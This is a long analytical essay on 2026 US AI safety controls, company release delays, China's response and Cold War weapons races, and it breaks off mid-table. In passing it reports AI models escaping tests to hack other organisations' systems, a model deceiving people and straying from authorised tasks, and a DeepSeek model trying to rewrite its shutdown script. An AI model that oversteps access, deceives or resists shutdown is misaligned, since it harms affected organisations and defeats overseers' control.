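The June order gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to do their work, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). On August 4, the White House met Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to discuss a framework for reviewing frontier models before launch. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported no plan to publish the details. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, described the meeting as an attempt to end confusion over how the government would regulate frontier models, and reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy with the secrecy.

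On September 9, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release the framework. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), praised the administration's efforts to advance AI safely but objected to a confidential process that gave the government priority access to models. The framework was still secret on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Conner listed several things outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covered, who could read it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

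The label fairly describes the pressure on companies, though not the law. The order creates no licence, and a developer may decline the review. But after June 12, every developer knew that the Commerce Department could force a model offline within hours of sending a letter. Few companies would want to risk the department's response to a model they had refused to submit.

The government has good reason to keep the tests secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass them. It has less obvious reason to hide which models need a review or how long a review can take. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell how many models have gone through review or how many days each was delayed. Anthropic still released Fable 5.1 at the start of September and Fable 5.2 in November, so the reviews cannot have blocked its releases for long.

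### The Accord of September 29

By September, the government was less worried about what criminals might do with AI than it had been about what the models did by themselves. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, after reaching the internet from tests. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term that he now prefers to "artificial intelligence". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

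- Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking other systems.
- A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that repairs happen.

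The Accord creates no new legal requirements, though it states that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It sets no waiting period or limit on speed, so Gan expected it to leave the race unchanged. It could delay a model only if an auditor found a problem and the board chose to stop.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. It also mentions a *New York Times* investigation, published the same day, which found that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team can't do much if executives ignore it, so the Accord depends heavily on the outside auditors and the boards.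 Trump also plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). At the same event, he backed a rapid expansion of data centres.

### Delays that the companies chose

The day before the Accord, news came out that OpenAI had dropped its plan to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI never released it, and customers waited a few weeks for a better model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November.

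Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks affected an earlier stage, pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large body of text and other data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Amodei disclosed the delay on November 30. StanislavKrym quotes him as saying that it runs from November to January. Amodei wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its trained parameters from theft, and he said that no incident had prompted the decision.

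One commenter under StanislavKrym's post doubted that the delay was real, asking whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the time on the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if such a public claim by the company's chief executive were false, someone inside would probably expose it. Outsiders can't check either suggestion, which is a good argument for the embedded evaluators that Amodei has proposed.

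Lifland estimates that the delay, taken at face value, sets dangerous capabilities back by only two to three days. Along with the delay, Amodei announced that Anthropic will, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in its research on more capable AI. This measure sounds smaller, but Lifland expects it to have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, he estimates that full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months.

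Part of Anthropic's delay may even lengthen the American lead, because security work can make the model's parameters harder to steal. A rival that stole them would have the finished model at once, without having to copy its answers one by one. In Gan's model, halving what the follower learns from the leader adds almost three months to the time the leader can pause, about twice the length of Anthropic's delay. Nobody knows whether six weeks of security work could achieve a gain close to that, but even a small part of it would outweigh a loss of two or three days.

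### What safety rules would cost

Before any of these controls existed, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated that safety rules would shift the race by 1 to 2 percent. His estimate starts with the cost of testing. He put the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models, at about $5 million and $15 million, and allowed $25 million for a large company to do similar work. He guessed that training GPT-6 would cost between $25 billion and $75 billion, so testing would add at most a thousandth to that cost.

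People at AI laboratories told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested a total of 1 percent. He adds another 1 percent for the rules that safety advocates would probably ask for next, such as requiring outside audits and chips that report their location. If America could otherwise train a model ten times as large as China's best, these rules would reduce that to about 9.8 times.

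Alexander equates the tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. If every doubling of computing power is worth the same number of months, his 2 percent equals log(1.02)/log(10), or about 0.9 percent, of the lead. The rules would then use up three days of a one-year lead or six days of a two-year lead. Researchers measured leads of only three to eight months in 2026, so the delay would be closer to one or two days.

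The result is not very sensitive to Alexander's guesses about money. If the rules added 10 percent to training costs, five times his estimate, they would use up about 4 percent of the lead, or 15 to 30 days of his one to two years. He concedes that ten rules this expensive might together tip a close race. By the same calculation, they would use up about 41 percent of the lead, or 5 to 10 months.

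Alexander thinks people who worry about China should look at chip exports instead. He cites projections by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that sales of Nvidia's advanced chips to China would shrink the American advantage in computing power from at least tenfold to about twofold. On the same scale, that would shorten a one- to two-year lead by 8 to 17 months. He criticises Sacks in particular for opposing safety rules because of China while working to loosen the export controls. The criticism is fair unless someone believes, as Nvidia does, that selling chips to China helps America in the long run.

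But Alexander's estimate was for a different kind of caution. The state laws he examined, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, mainly require companies to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic risks, report what they find and protect whistleblowers. Complying costs money, which a rich company can afford. The 2026 controls delay releases, and no company can buy back the lost days. This table compares these delays with his estimate, using a lead of 95 days, the measured gap when Kimi K3 came out, and one of eight months, CAISI's estimate from the spring.

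| Measure | Delay | Share of a 95-day lead | Share of an eight-month lead | Which lead it shortens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that add 2% to training costs | 1 to 2 days | 0.9% | 0.9% | Internal |
| Limited preview of GPT-5.6 | 13 days | 14% | 5% | Released |
| Suspension of Fable 5 | 19 days | 20% | 8% | Released, perhaps also internal |
| Review under the June order | Up to 30 days | Up to 32% | Up to 12% | Released |
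| Review as first proposed | 90 days | 95% | 37% | Released |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, as modelled | 2 to 3 days | 2 to 3% | About 1% | Internal |

The release controls used up to 35 times as large a share of the lead as the rules Alexander had in mind. Trump's worry about the first draft of his order was also reasonable on its own terms. A 90-day review could have used up nearly the whole lead in released models if Chinese developers had released theirs without waiting and the review had been added to the companies' own tests. However, if development continues during the reviews, the country loses this time only once, as in the example of the six-month lead.

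Alexander also argues that some safety rules could speed America up relative to China. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. He adds that modest rules now might prevent an overreaction later. The events of June only partly support this. The government did react abruptly, without a catastrophe to provoke it, but it had helped test Anthropic's Fable 5 before the launch, and the model was still recalled three days after release.

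### Which measures slowed development

None of the government's measures required a laboratory to stop training models. The June order covers access before release, and the Accord calls for companies to monitor training but does not limit it. OpenAI could keep working on successors to GPT-5.6 during the limited preview, and Anthropic could keep working on successors to Fable 5 while that model was offline.

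The Commerce Department's letter came closest to slowing development, because it also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the two models. These employees had to use older models for their research for up to 19 days. Nobody has published how many people this affected or how much work they lost. A rule written to keep a model from foreign customers may therefore have taken up more research time than a 30-day review would have, if the laboratory can use its model freely during the review.

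The controls also took up staff time. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled its safeguards staff by moving people from other teams, and it then spent two more weeks on a single jailbreak. It has since promised the government dedicated teams and a significant amount of computing power for testing and joint research. Some of these people would otherwise have been making models more capable. But better safeguards also allowed the company to sell Fable 5 to everyone, so not all of this time was lost.

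Anthropic's own decisions affected development more directly than anything the government did. The company postponed a training run and agreed to keep each new model out of its capabilities research for two weeks, though no American official had required either step. Other laboratories were free to continue, so these steps probably affected the country's lead less than Anthropic's own.

### Why the timing of Kimi K3 proves little

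Kimi K3 came out in mid-July, two weeks after Fable 5 returned and about a week after GPT-5.6 went on general release. Sacks responded with his complaint about federal approval of new models. The order of events could give the impression that American caution had let China catch up.

The dates make that unlikely. Moonshot released K3 33 days after the Commerce Department's letter. A model of that size takes much longer to build, so Moonshot must have started well before the letter. The American model that K3 matched on Raschka's measure was 95 days older. It dated from April, before the order, the suspension or the limited preview, so none of them could have changed the 95-day gap. The United States had also lost most of its late-2022 lead by January 2025, long before Washington restricted the release of any model.

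Chinese companies also had no comparable model to offer customers who lost access in June. The strongest Chinese model then available was about six months behind the frontier, and Anthropic's customers could still use its older models, which were not as far behind. By the time K3 was released, both American restrictions had ended.

Cause and effect may also run partly in the other direction. The government intervened in June because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unusually capable, and a follower's next release tends to look like a surge when it comes soon after the leader's. In the autumn, a comfortable lead may have made caution easier. One commenter on Anthropic's training delay suggested that the company could accept the delay because Chinese developers had begun to fall behind once distillation became harder. This is an outsider's guess, but if it is right, caution followed from a growing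 lead, and simply comparing dates would make slowing down look better for the lead than it is.

Supporters of the controls can't use the case to show that caution doesn't reduce the lead, either. The delays lasted 13 to 19 days, while estimates of the lead differ by months, and some show it growing in the autumn while others show it shrinking. A loss of two weeks would not show up in measurements that rough. To detect it, researchers would need to know when American laboratories finished each model internally and how long it then waited for the government. CAISI is well placed to collect both, since it sees many of these models before the public does.

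## How China has responded to American caution

People who argue for racing assume that China will keep developing AI while America holds back, and will take advantage of it. A rival can exploit caution, for instance by speeding up its research or courting customers who are waiting for a delayed model. But it can also become more cautious itself, or ignore what America does and keep to its own pace. A rival that ignores American caution still catches up with a leader that stops developing, but it gains much less from a delay in release. American acceleration also wouldn't provoke it.

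### What officials say and what they want to win

In Shanghai on July 17, 2026, Xi Jinping said that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" of AI, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In January 2025 his vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, had warned the World Economic Forum about "reckless competition among countries". MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, collected such statements to show that China is willing to coordinate, but none of the official statements commits China to slowing down.

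At the same conference, Hajdari reports, Xi urged countries to embrace the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI. Xi also launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body whose 29 founding members include no major Western democracy. Chinese leaders seem to want international rules that they help write, and to keep developing AI in the meantime.

It is less clear whether they are building towards the most capable general models. The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* (2026) describes an ambition to lead the world in cutting-edge AI, under increasingly complex rules. But the main targets in the State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 are for use, with adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. China has also overtaken the United States in the rollout of robotics, according to Hajdari.

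Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this direction to both Beijing's priorities and constraints on the industry. Their relative weight matters for an American government deciding how cautious to be. If Beijing simply prefers adoption, an American pause at the frontier gives it little it wants. If Chinese companies work on cheap, efficient models because they lack chips, they may turn to the frontier when they get more. Moonshot and DeepSeek already compete there as well as they can.

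The United States and China also compete for adoption, and release delays affect that competition more directly than they affect research. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di urges China to win over third countries with open-source technology and low prices. A late American release gives Chinese companies more time to do that, even if the American laboratory's research has not slowed.

### How commentators read the American debate

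Li (2026) reports in *Kimi K3 under fire, part 2* that Chinese officials and state media treated the American accusations against Kimi K3 in July as part of a campaign to contain China. They suspected the same of Amodei's September essay calling for a slowdown. An editorial in the Global Times, a state-backed tabloid, called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to the Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

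Four days after the essay, the paper extended this reading to Amodei's American opponents. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) argues that those who want to slow down and those who refuse to stop share the goal of containing China. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst Qi interviewed, said that American officials want to preserve their country's dominance, while companies talk about slowing down to keep competitors from closing the gap. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the safety argument a "face-saving excuse" for companies whose huge investments have not given them an overwhelming edge.

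The claim is partly right about Amodei. He wants the democracies to keep their lead, and Stan (2026) notes in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the essay calling for a slowdown also urged Washington to deny China advanced chips and the machines for making them. A Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that he was asking China to accept second place permanently. But his plan would also bind American companies, including his own, which makes it less likely that the aim is to contain China. And if caution and haste are both taken as proof of hostility, no American policy could count as evidence against the claim.

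Ma predicted that "no company will actually slow down." Within two weeks, news came out that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and in November Anthropic postponed its training run. Ma was wrong if the companies' accounts are true, but nobody in Beijing can check them. American supporters of racing have the same suspicion about China.

*US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, also suggests commercial motives for these calls. Amodei's essay appeared the day after news that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, when the company was committing more than $100 billion to Amazon's data centres over ten years. Liu Dian of Fudan University argues that audits and safety tests would slow smaller competitors more than the leaders. The article quotes Sacks, a leading American advocate of racing, who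 made the same argument against pacing when he accused the companies of pretending to be "purely altruistic".

Other Chinese voices are less hostile, even in state media. In February, the state newspaper China Daily carried a commentary by the AI scientist Zeng Yi arguing that it is "better to slow down a bit" for the sake of safety. He thought countries with advanced AI had the greater duty to prevent reckless development of superintelligence. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, wants AI safety on the agenda of high-level talks because the worst risks cross borders. The Global Times itself published *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), which reported Chinese experts' view that no winner of the race could escape AI's dangers. These commentators give Beijing arguments for a deal, but their views, like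 those of the Global Times, are not statements of policy.

### What the rules require

China regulated the release of AI models before the United States did. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion. The measures exempt AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in China, so, like the American review of 2026, they regulate access but not development. Chinese reviewers also check whether a model's answers are politically acceptable.

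Under these rules, a Chinese company cannot always release a model the day it is ready. But the rules are three years older than the American controls, so they can't be a response to them. A model that refuses to discuss forbidden politics may also still help someone break into a bank.

### What Moonshot and DeepSeek have done

Two recent company decisions address dangerous abilities more directly. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The model's predecessor had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. It then published the parameters, so anyone with enough skill and computing power can now try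 to train the missing knowledge back in.

On December 3, DeepSeek published a policy that could stop it from releasing a model's parameters at all. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, describes how it works. DeepSeek tests each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area it compares the model with what other developers already offer, and assigns it to one of three tiers:

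| Tier | The model's ability in that area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the ordinary safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Further analysis of the worst risks, strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
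| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Committee approval and evidence of a sufficient safety margin |

Before publishing a model, DeepSeek tests it without the filters it runs on its own service, because those filters don't come with the download. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 percent of the time without filters and 12 percent with them.

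DeepSeek's tiers depend on what other companies release. If Moonshot releases a model that is better at hacking, DeepSeek's next model may drop from L2 to L1 without being any safer. By contrast, if American companies keep their best models off the market, a DeepSeek model reaches L3 at a lower level of ability, because DeepSeek compares its models with closed ones that customers can use in their own software through an API. A delay by the US government could therefore make DeepSeek slightly more cautious, provided the company follows its own policy.

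It is uncertain how much DeepSeek's policy will restrain the company. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and teams, and it invites outside experts only when it sees a need. Liu doubts that any AI company will keep voluntary promises when safety conflicts with profit. The policy also governs only release, so DeepSeek can keep developing a model that it considers too dangerous to publish.

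Neither decision shows that the companies were reciprocating American caution. British and American testers had found in July that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and a company that wants foreign customers has a commercial reason to fix that. Liu places DeepSeek's policy alongside recent safety measures at OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that safety expectations may be spreading through the industry. That would make American caution more valuable, because Chinese companies might copy some of it, as they do other American methods.

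### Open weights and scarce chips

Chinese companies kept publishing their models throughout the American restrictions. Stanford HAI, a research institute, notes that even Baidu, which had kept its models closed, began to release some of them. Open release makes misuse harder to control, but it is also a sign that China is not using American delays to race ahead in secret. A government that wanted a decisive advantage would hide its best models and methods from the Americans. However, the Chinese government could still keep a stronger model hidden while the country's companies publish weaker ones.

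A laboratory that trains fewer models or releases them late may be short of chips rather than exercising restraint. Hajdari reports that many Chinese laboratories don't have enough computing power for extensive safety training and have concentrated on capability instead. Export controls may therefore slow Chinese AI development while making each model less safe. This is a drawback of Amodei's preferred way of protecting the lead, because a catastrophe caused by a Chinese model would also affect other countries. Selling China more chips might not help, since companies could use those for capability too.

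### Which American signals Beijing could believe

If Chinese commentators suspect every American motive, Washington has to do something that an insincere government would not do. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could make a believable promise never to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it became able to do so easily. Developing AI slowly is a different kind of restraint, but it raises the same problem, because Beijing has to judge what America will do later from what it does now.

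They think an American government that behaves well while China can retaliate may behave differently once AI has made it far stronger. Governments also change, so one president's sincere promise may mean little to the next. Private assurances are "cheap talk", because a government with bad intentions can give them just as easily.

An American sacrifice doesn't necessarily show Beijing what America intends. Suppose, using invented numbers, that avoiding a Chinese attack is worth 50 to any American government, and that dominating China is worth another 100 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would sacrifice up to 50 to make a gesture that prevented the attack, but the aggressive one would sacrifice up to 150, because it also wants the chance to dominate China later. Beijing therefore learns nothing about American intentions from a sacrifice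 that America makes regardless of what it does next. A penalty that applies only if America breaks its promise can be convincing, but in this example it has to be larger than 100.

The table applies this reasoning to measures that Patell and Guest propose and to the American controls of 2026:

| American measure | What it would cost the United States | Why Beijing might or might not believe it |
|---|---|---|
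| Private assurance | Almost nothing | Any government could give it |
| Public promise | Its reputation, if it breaks the promise | Voters may forgive a broken promise to a rival, and a dominant country may not need a good name |
| Quiet release delay | Up to 30 days of sales and of the released lead | Beijing can't see it, and it does not limit what America does afterwards |
| Respect for other countries' sovereignty written into the rules for a model's behaviour | Little at first | Beijing can read published rules, but developers can change them or fail to make a model follow them |
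| Valuable assets held in escrow, which America loses if it breaks its promise | The use of the assets, and their full value if it cheats | Believable if the assets are worth more than dominance |
| Chips that prevent certain abilities | Perhaps several years of development, and some useful research | The strongest guarantee, if inspectors can check the chips and rule out secret data centres |

A quiet release delay is a weak signal of caution. The government keeps its review framework secret, so Beijing can't tell how long a model waited or why. The laboratory keeps developing during the delay, and a government intent on racing would also want a model's security holes fixed before it goes on sale. The June order also gives American officials access before anyone else. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private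 company, as an extension of American state power. Researchers who hold that view may see a month of exclusive government access as preparation for using the model against China.

Washington could make the same delay more informative without giving up much. It could announce when a review starts and ends, publish the kinds of danger it tests for, and promise not to use the model for military purposes in the meantime. Beijing couldn't verify the promise about military use, but a Chinese regulator could at least match a published date. A delay in development that outside inspectors confirmed would be a much stronger signal, but it would also give up part of the internal lead.

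The United States may not need to reassure Beijing completely. Patell and Guest point out that Chinese leaders may doubt that AI can bring lasting dominance, or that America is close to it. In that case, a moderate increase in trust could be enough to prevent a war. The reassurance also only needs to last until China catches up, which might take months at the current gap. Patell and Guest think a combination of several weak measures may work even if no single one would.

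### The talks of 2026

The US and Chinese governments had held talks on AI safety before Trump returned to office, and they returned to the subject in 2026. At a meeting in New York on September 20, Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed a system for warning each other about AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the two sides kept chip controls out of the talks. Less than a week later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which match closely apart from the White House's use of Trump's term "super intelligence". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed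 up work on military crisis communications.

Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A week after Bessent's remarks, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

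Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than the November 2024 agreement, in which Xi and President Biden said only that AI should not control nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) also reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails", a phrase that commits neither side to anything specific. Washington had tightened its chip controls shortly before the meeting,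 which probably made its talk of shared safety less convincing.

The talks produced ways to communicate and a principle for military use, but no limit on how fast either country develops AI. In Patell and Guest's terms, most of this is cheap talk. They still think diplomacy is useful, because governments need a place to negotiate commitments that demand more of them, and because repeated contact helps each notice when the other's intentions change. The incident channel could be useful even if the two governments don't trust each other's intentions. If a swarm of American agents escaped and attacked Chinese networks, a quick warning might persuade Beijing that it was an accident.

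### How to tell exploitation from reciprocity

So far, China seems to have kept to its own pace rather than exploiting or reciprocating American caution. Its release rules came first, its companies continued to publish models, and they plausibly adopted their new safeguards for commercial reasons. This supports half of the racing argument's premise, since China did not stop when America hesitated. There is little sign that China sped up in response, but the American delays were too short to be a good test.

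Better evidence would come from situations in which the two kinds of rival would act differently:

| Situation | A rival that exploits caution | A rival that reciprocates |
|---|---|---|
| America announces a long delay | The state gives its laboratories more chips, or they bring releases forward | Chinese companies hold back comparable models soon afterwards |
| DeepSeek finishes an L3 model | It publishes the parameters anyway or loosens the tiers | It withholds them at a cost to itself and explains what the tests found |
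| Chinese laboratories get many more chips | They spend nearly all of them on capability | They also do the safety training that they could not afford before |
| A Chinese model causes a serious incident | Washington finds out from spies or the press | Beijing uses the alert channel early |
| Beijing revises its rules | They still cover only public services | They also cover powerful models inside companies, and foreign experts can see the results |

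A single case of Chinese restraint would be weak evidence that China is reciprocating American caution, since a company might delay a model because it doesn't work. If Chinese delays repeatedly follow American ones and end when America resumes, reciprocity becomes a better explanation than scarce chips or technical trouble.

The end of open-weight releases would be the hardest change to interpret. DeepSeek might stop publishing its strongest models because they had become too dangerous, or because the state wanted to keep them from the United States. If the company still sold access to the models and published its safety tests, caution would be the more likely reason. If the models were no longer publicly available and their developers were receiving more chips, the US government would have good reason to suspect that China was racing ahead.

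## Earlier weapons races in which restraint was at issue

American officials can only guess how Beijing would use a long American pause in AI development. Historians know much more about what rivals were doing in older contests, because they can draw on captured documents, defectors' accounts and opened archives. In four of these contests, Americans feared that a rival would gain an advantage if the United States held back. The United States raced to build the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and long-range missiles, but gave up biological weapons.

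### The German bomb

European scientists who had fled the Nazis began the push for an atomic bomb in Britain and the United States because they feared that Hitler would get one first. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2015) dates the peak of American fear to mid-1942 in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?* In June of that year, Arthur Compton, who headed the bomb research in Chicago, warned that Germany could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. He had no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that German physicists knew as much as he did. His warning also helped the case for the faster American programme he wanted.

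In the same year, Germany decided not to make a bomb a priority. Its officials thought the work would take an immense effort and that the Americans were also very unlikely to succeed. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, estimate that Germany spent about 10 million marks on nuclear research during the war, a two-hundredth of what it spent on the V-2 rocket. Nobody in Germany properly worked out how a bomb would explode, although Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Britain, had done so within days in 1940. Popp, de Klerk and Reed conclude that a German bomb programme never started, and they dispute the historian Mark Walker's view that German scientists did as much as their materials allowed. Both sides agree that the German state never attempted the industrial effort a bomb required. Walker (2024), in *Hitler's Atomic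 Bomb*, adds that the Germans continued their research after 1942 partly because the Americans seemed to be working on a bomb.

The Allies were slow to learn that Germany was not close to having a bomb. Arjun Makhijani, an engineer who has studied the choice of targets for the bomb, cites an American report of August 1943 which warned that Germany might still be first if the war dragged on. By the end of that year, British intelligence had concluded that the German work was making no progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while any real doubt remained. In February the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, told members of Congress that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". By June he was describing the race in the past tense. In November the scientific head of the Allied mission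 that searched German laboratories reported that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Groves seems to have remained unsure until the following spring.

Some evidence that Germany was not rushing to build a bomb was publicly available during the war. German physicists published about 500 wartime papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays, including work by people whom a bomb project would have needed full time. Peierls read the German journals for the first few years of the war and found no sign of a crash programme. But in March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, examined a German paper that suggested the Germans were far behind and warned that it might be a deliberate deception, a suspicion that can be used to dismiss almost any sign of a rival's weakness.

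The American programme employed about 125,000 people at its peak in mid-1944, and Popp and colleagues think that its momentum by then ruled out stopping. Its target became Japan, which had no bomb to deter. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in December 1944, once he knew that Germany had given up its bomb project. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 article, he recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Colleagues who stayed told him that they were curious whether the bomb would work, hoped that it would shorten the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, cautions that Rotblat's departure was more complicated than the usual story of a purely ethical choice.

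Starting the Manhattan Project was reasonable. Popp and his co-authors think Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs if it had begun a determined effort by mid-1940, and nobody in Washington in 1942 could have ruled that out. The US government's mistake was not deciding in advance how it would judge whether the German threat was over. Hegseth and Trump also haven't set this kind of test in their case for racing in AI.

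### The hydrogen bomb

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb ended in August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. The physicist Edward Teller and his allies wanted to respond by developing a hydrogen bomb as fast as possible. It could be 1,000 times as powerful as an atomic bomb. Herbert York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), summarises their argument that the Soviets would build the weapon sooner or later, so an America that refused to build it would at best become a second-class power.

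The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, asked its scientific advisers whether to make an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb. In its report of October 30, the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, advised against it. All eight members present agreed, although they thought such an effort had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years. They objected that the bomb's power had no limit, so it might become "a weapon of genocide". Six wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite all countries to join a pledge not to develop it, and thought the United States could probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge.

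The majority had two answers to the fear that the Soviets would build a hydrogen bomb anyway. An American one would not deter them, and if they ever used theirs, America's large stock of atomic bombs could do comparable damage in return. To hedge its restraint, the committee recommended more atomic weapons for the battlefield and research on boosting, which uses a little fusion fuel to make an atomic bomb more powerful.

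Most of the commissioners shared the committee's doubts, but their report, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, said the Commission could not settle the matter by itself. President Harry Truman decided in January 1950 to go ahead. An essay in The New York Review of Books points out that neither government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative, and suggests that they missed a great opportunity for arms control.

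| Date | Country | Test | Explosive power |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1952 | United States | Mike, the first true hydrogen bomb, which weighed over 50 tons | 10 megatons |
| November 1952 | United States | King, a very large atomic bomb | 0.5 megatons |
| August 1953 | Soviet Union | "Joe 4", which used some fusion but could not be scaled up to megatons | 0.4 megatons |
| March 1954 | United States | Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that aircraft could carry | 15 megatons |
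| November 1955 | Soviet Union | First true Soviet hydrogen bomb | A few megatons |

### York's estimate of what a delay would have cost

York had helped build hydrogen bombs as the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory. In the 1975 article, which he expanded into the book *The Advisors* (1976), he asked what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice and the Soviets had ignored the American example.

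In this history, the United States still tests King in 1952 or earlier, so Joe 4 gives the Soviets nothing the Americans lack. But Joe 4 alarms Washington, which starts a crash programme in August 1953. The real programme took 33 months from Truman's decision to Mike, and at about that pace the United States would have tested a hydrogen bomb in April 1956. York thinks that better computers and the results of the boosting experiments could have brought the date forward to September 1955.

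In his worst plausible case, the Soviets would still have tested their bomb when they actually did. He thinks they would more likely have needed until 1957 or 1958, because there would have been no Mike test to show that a much better design existed.

| | First American hydrogen bomb | First Soviet hydrogen bomb | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 | 3 years |
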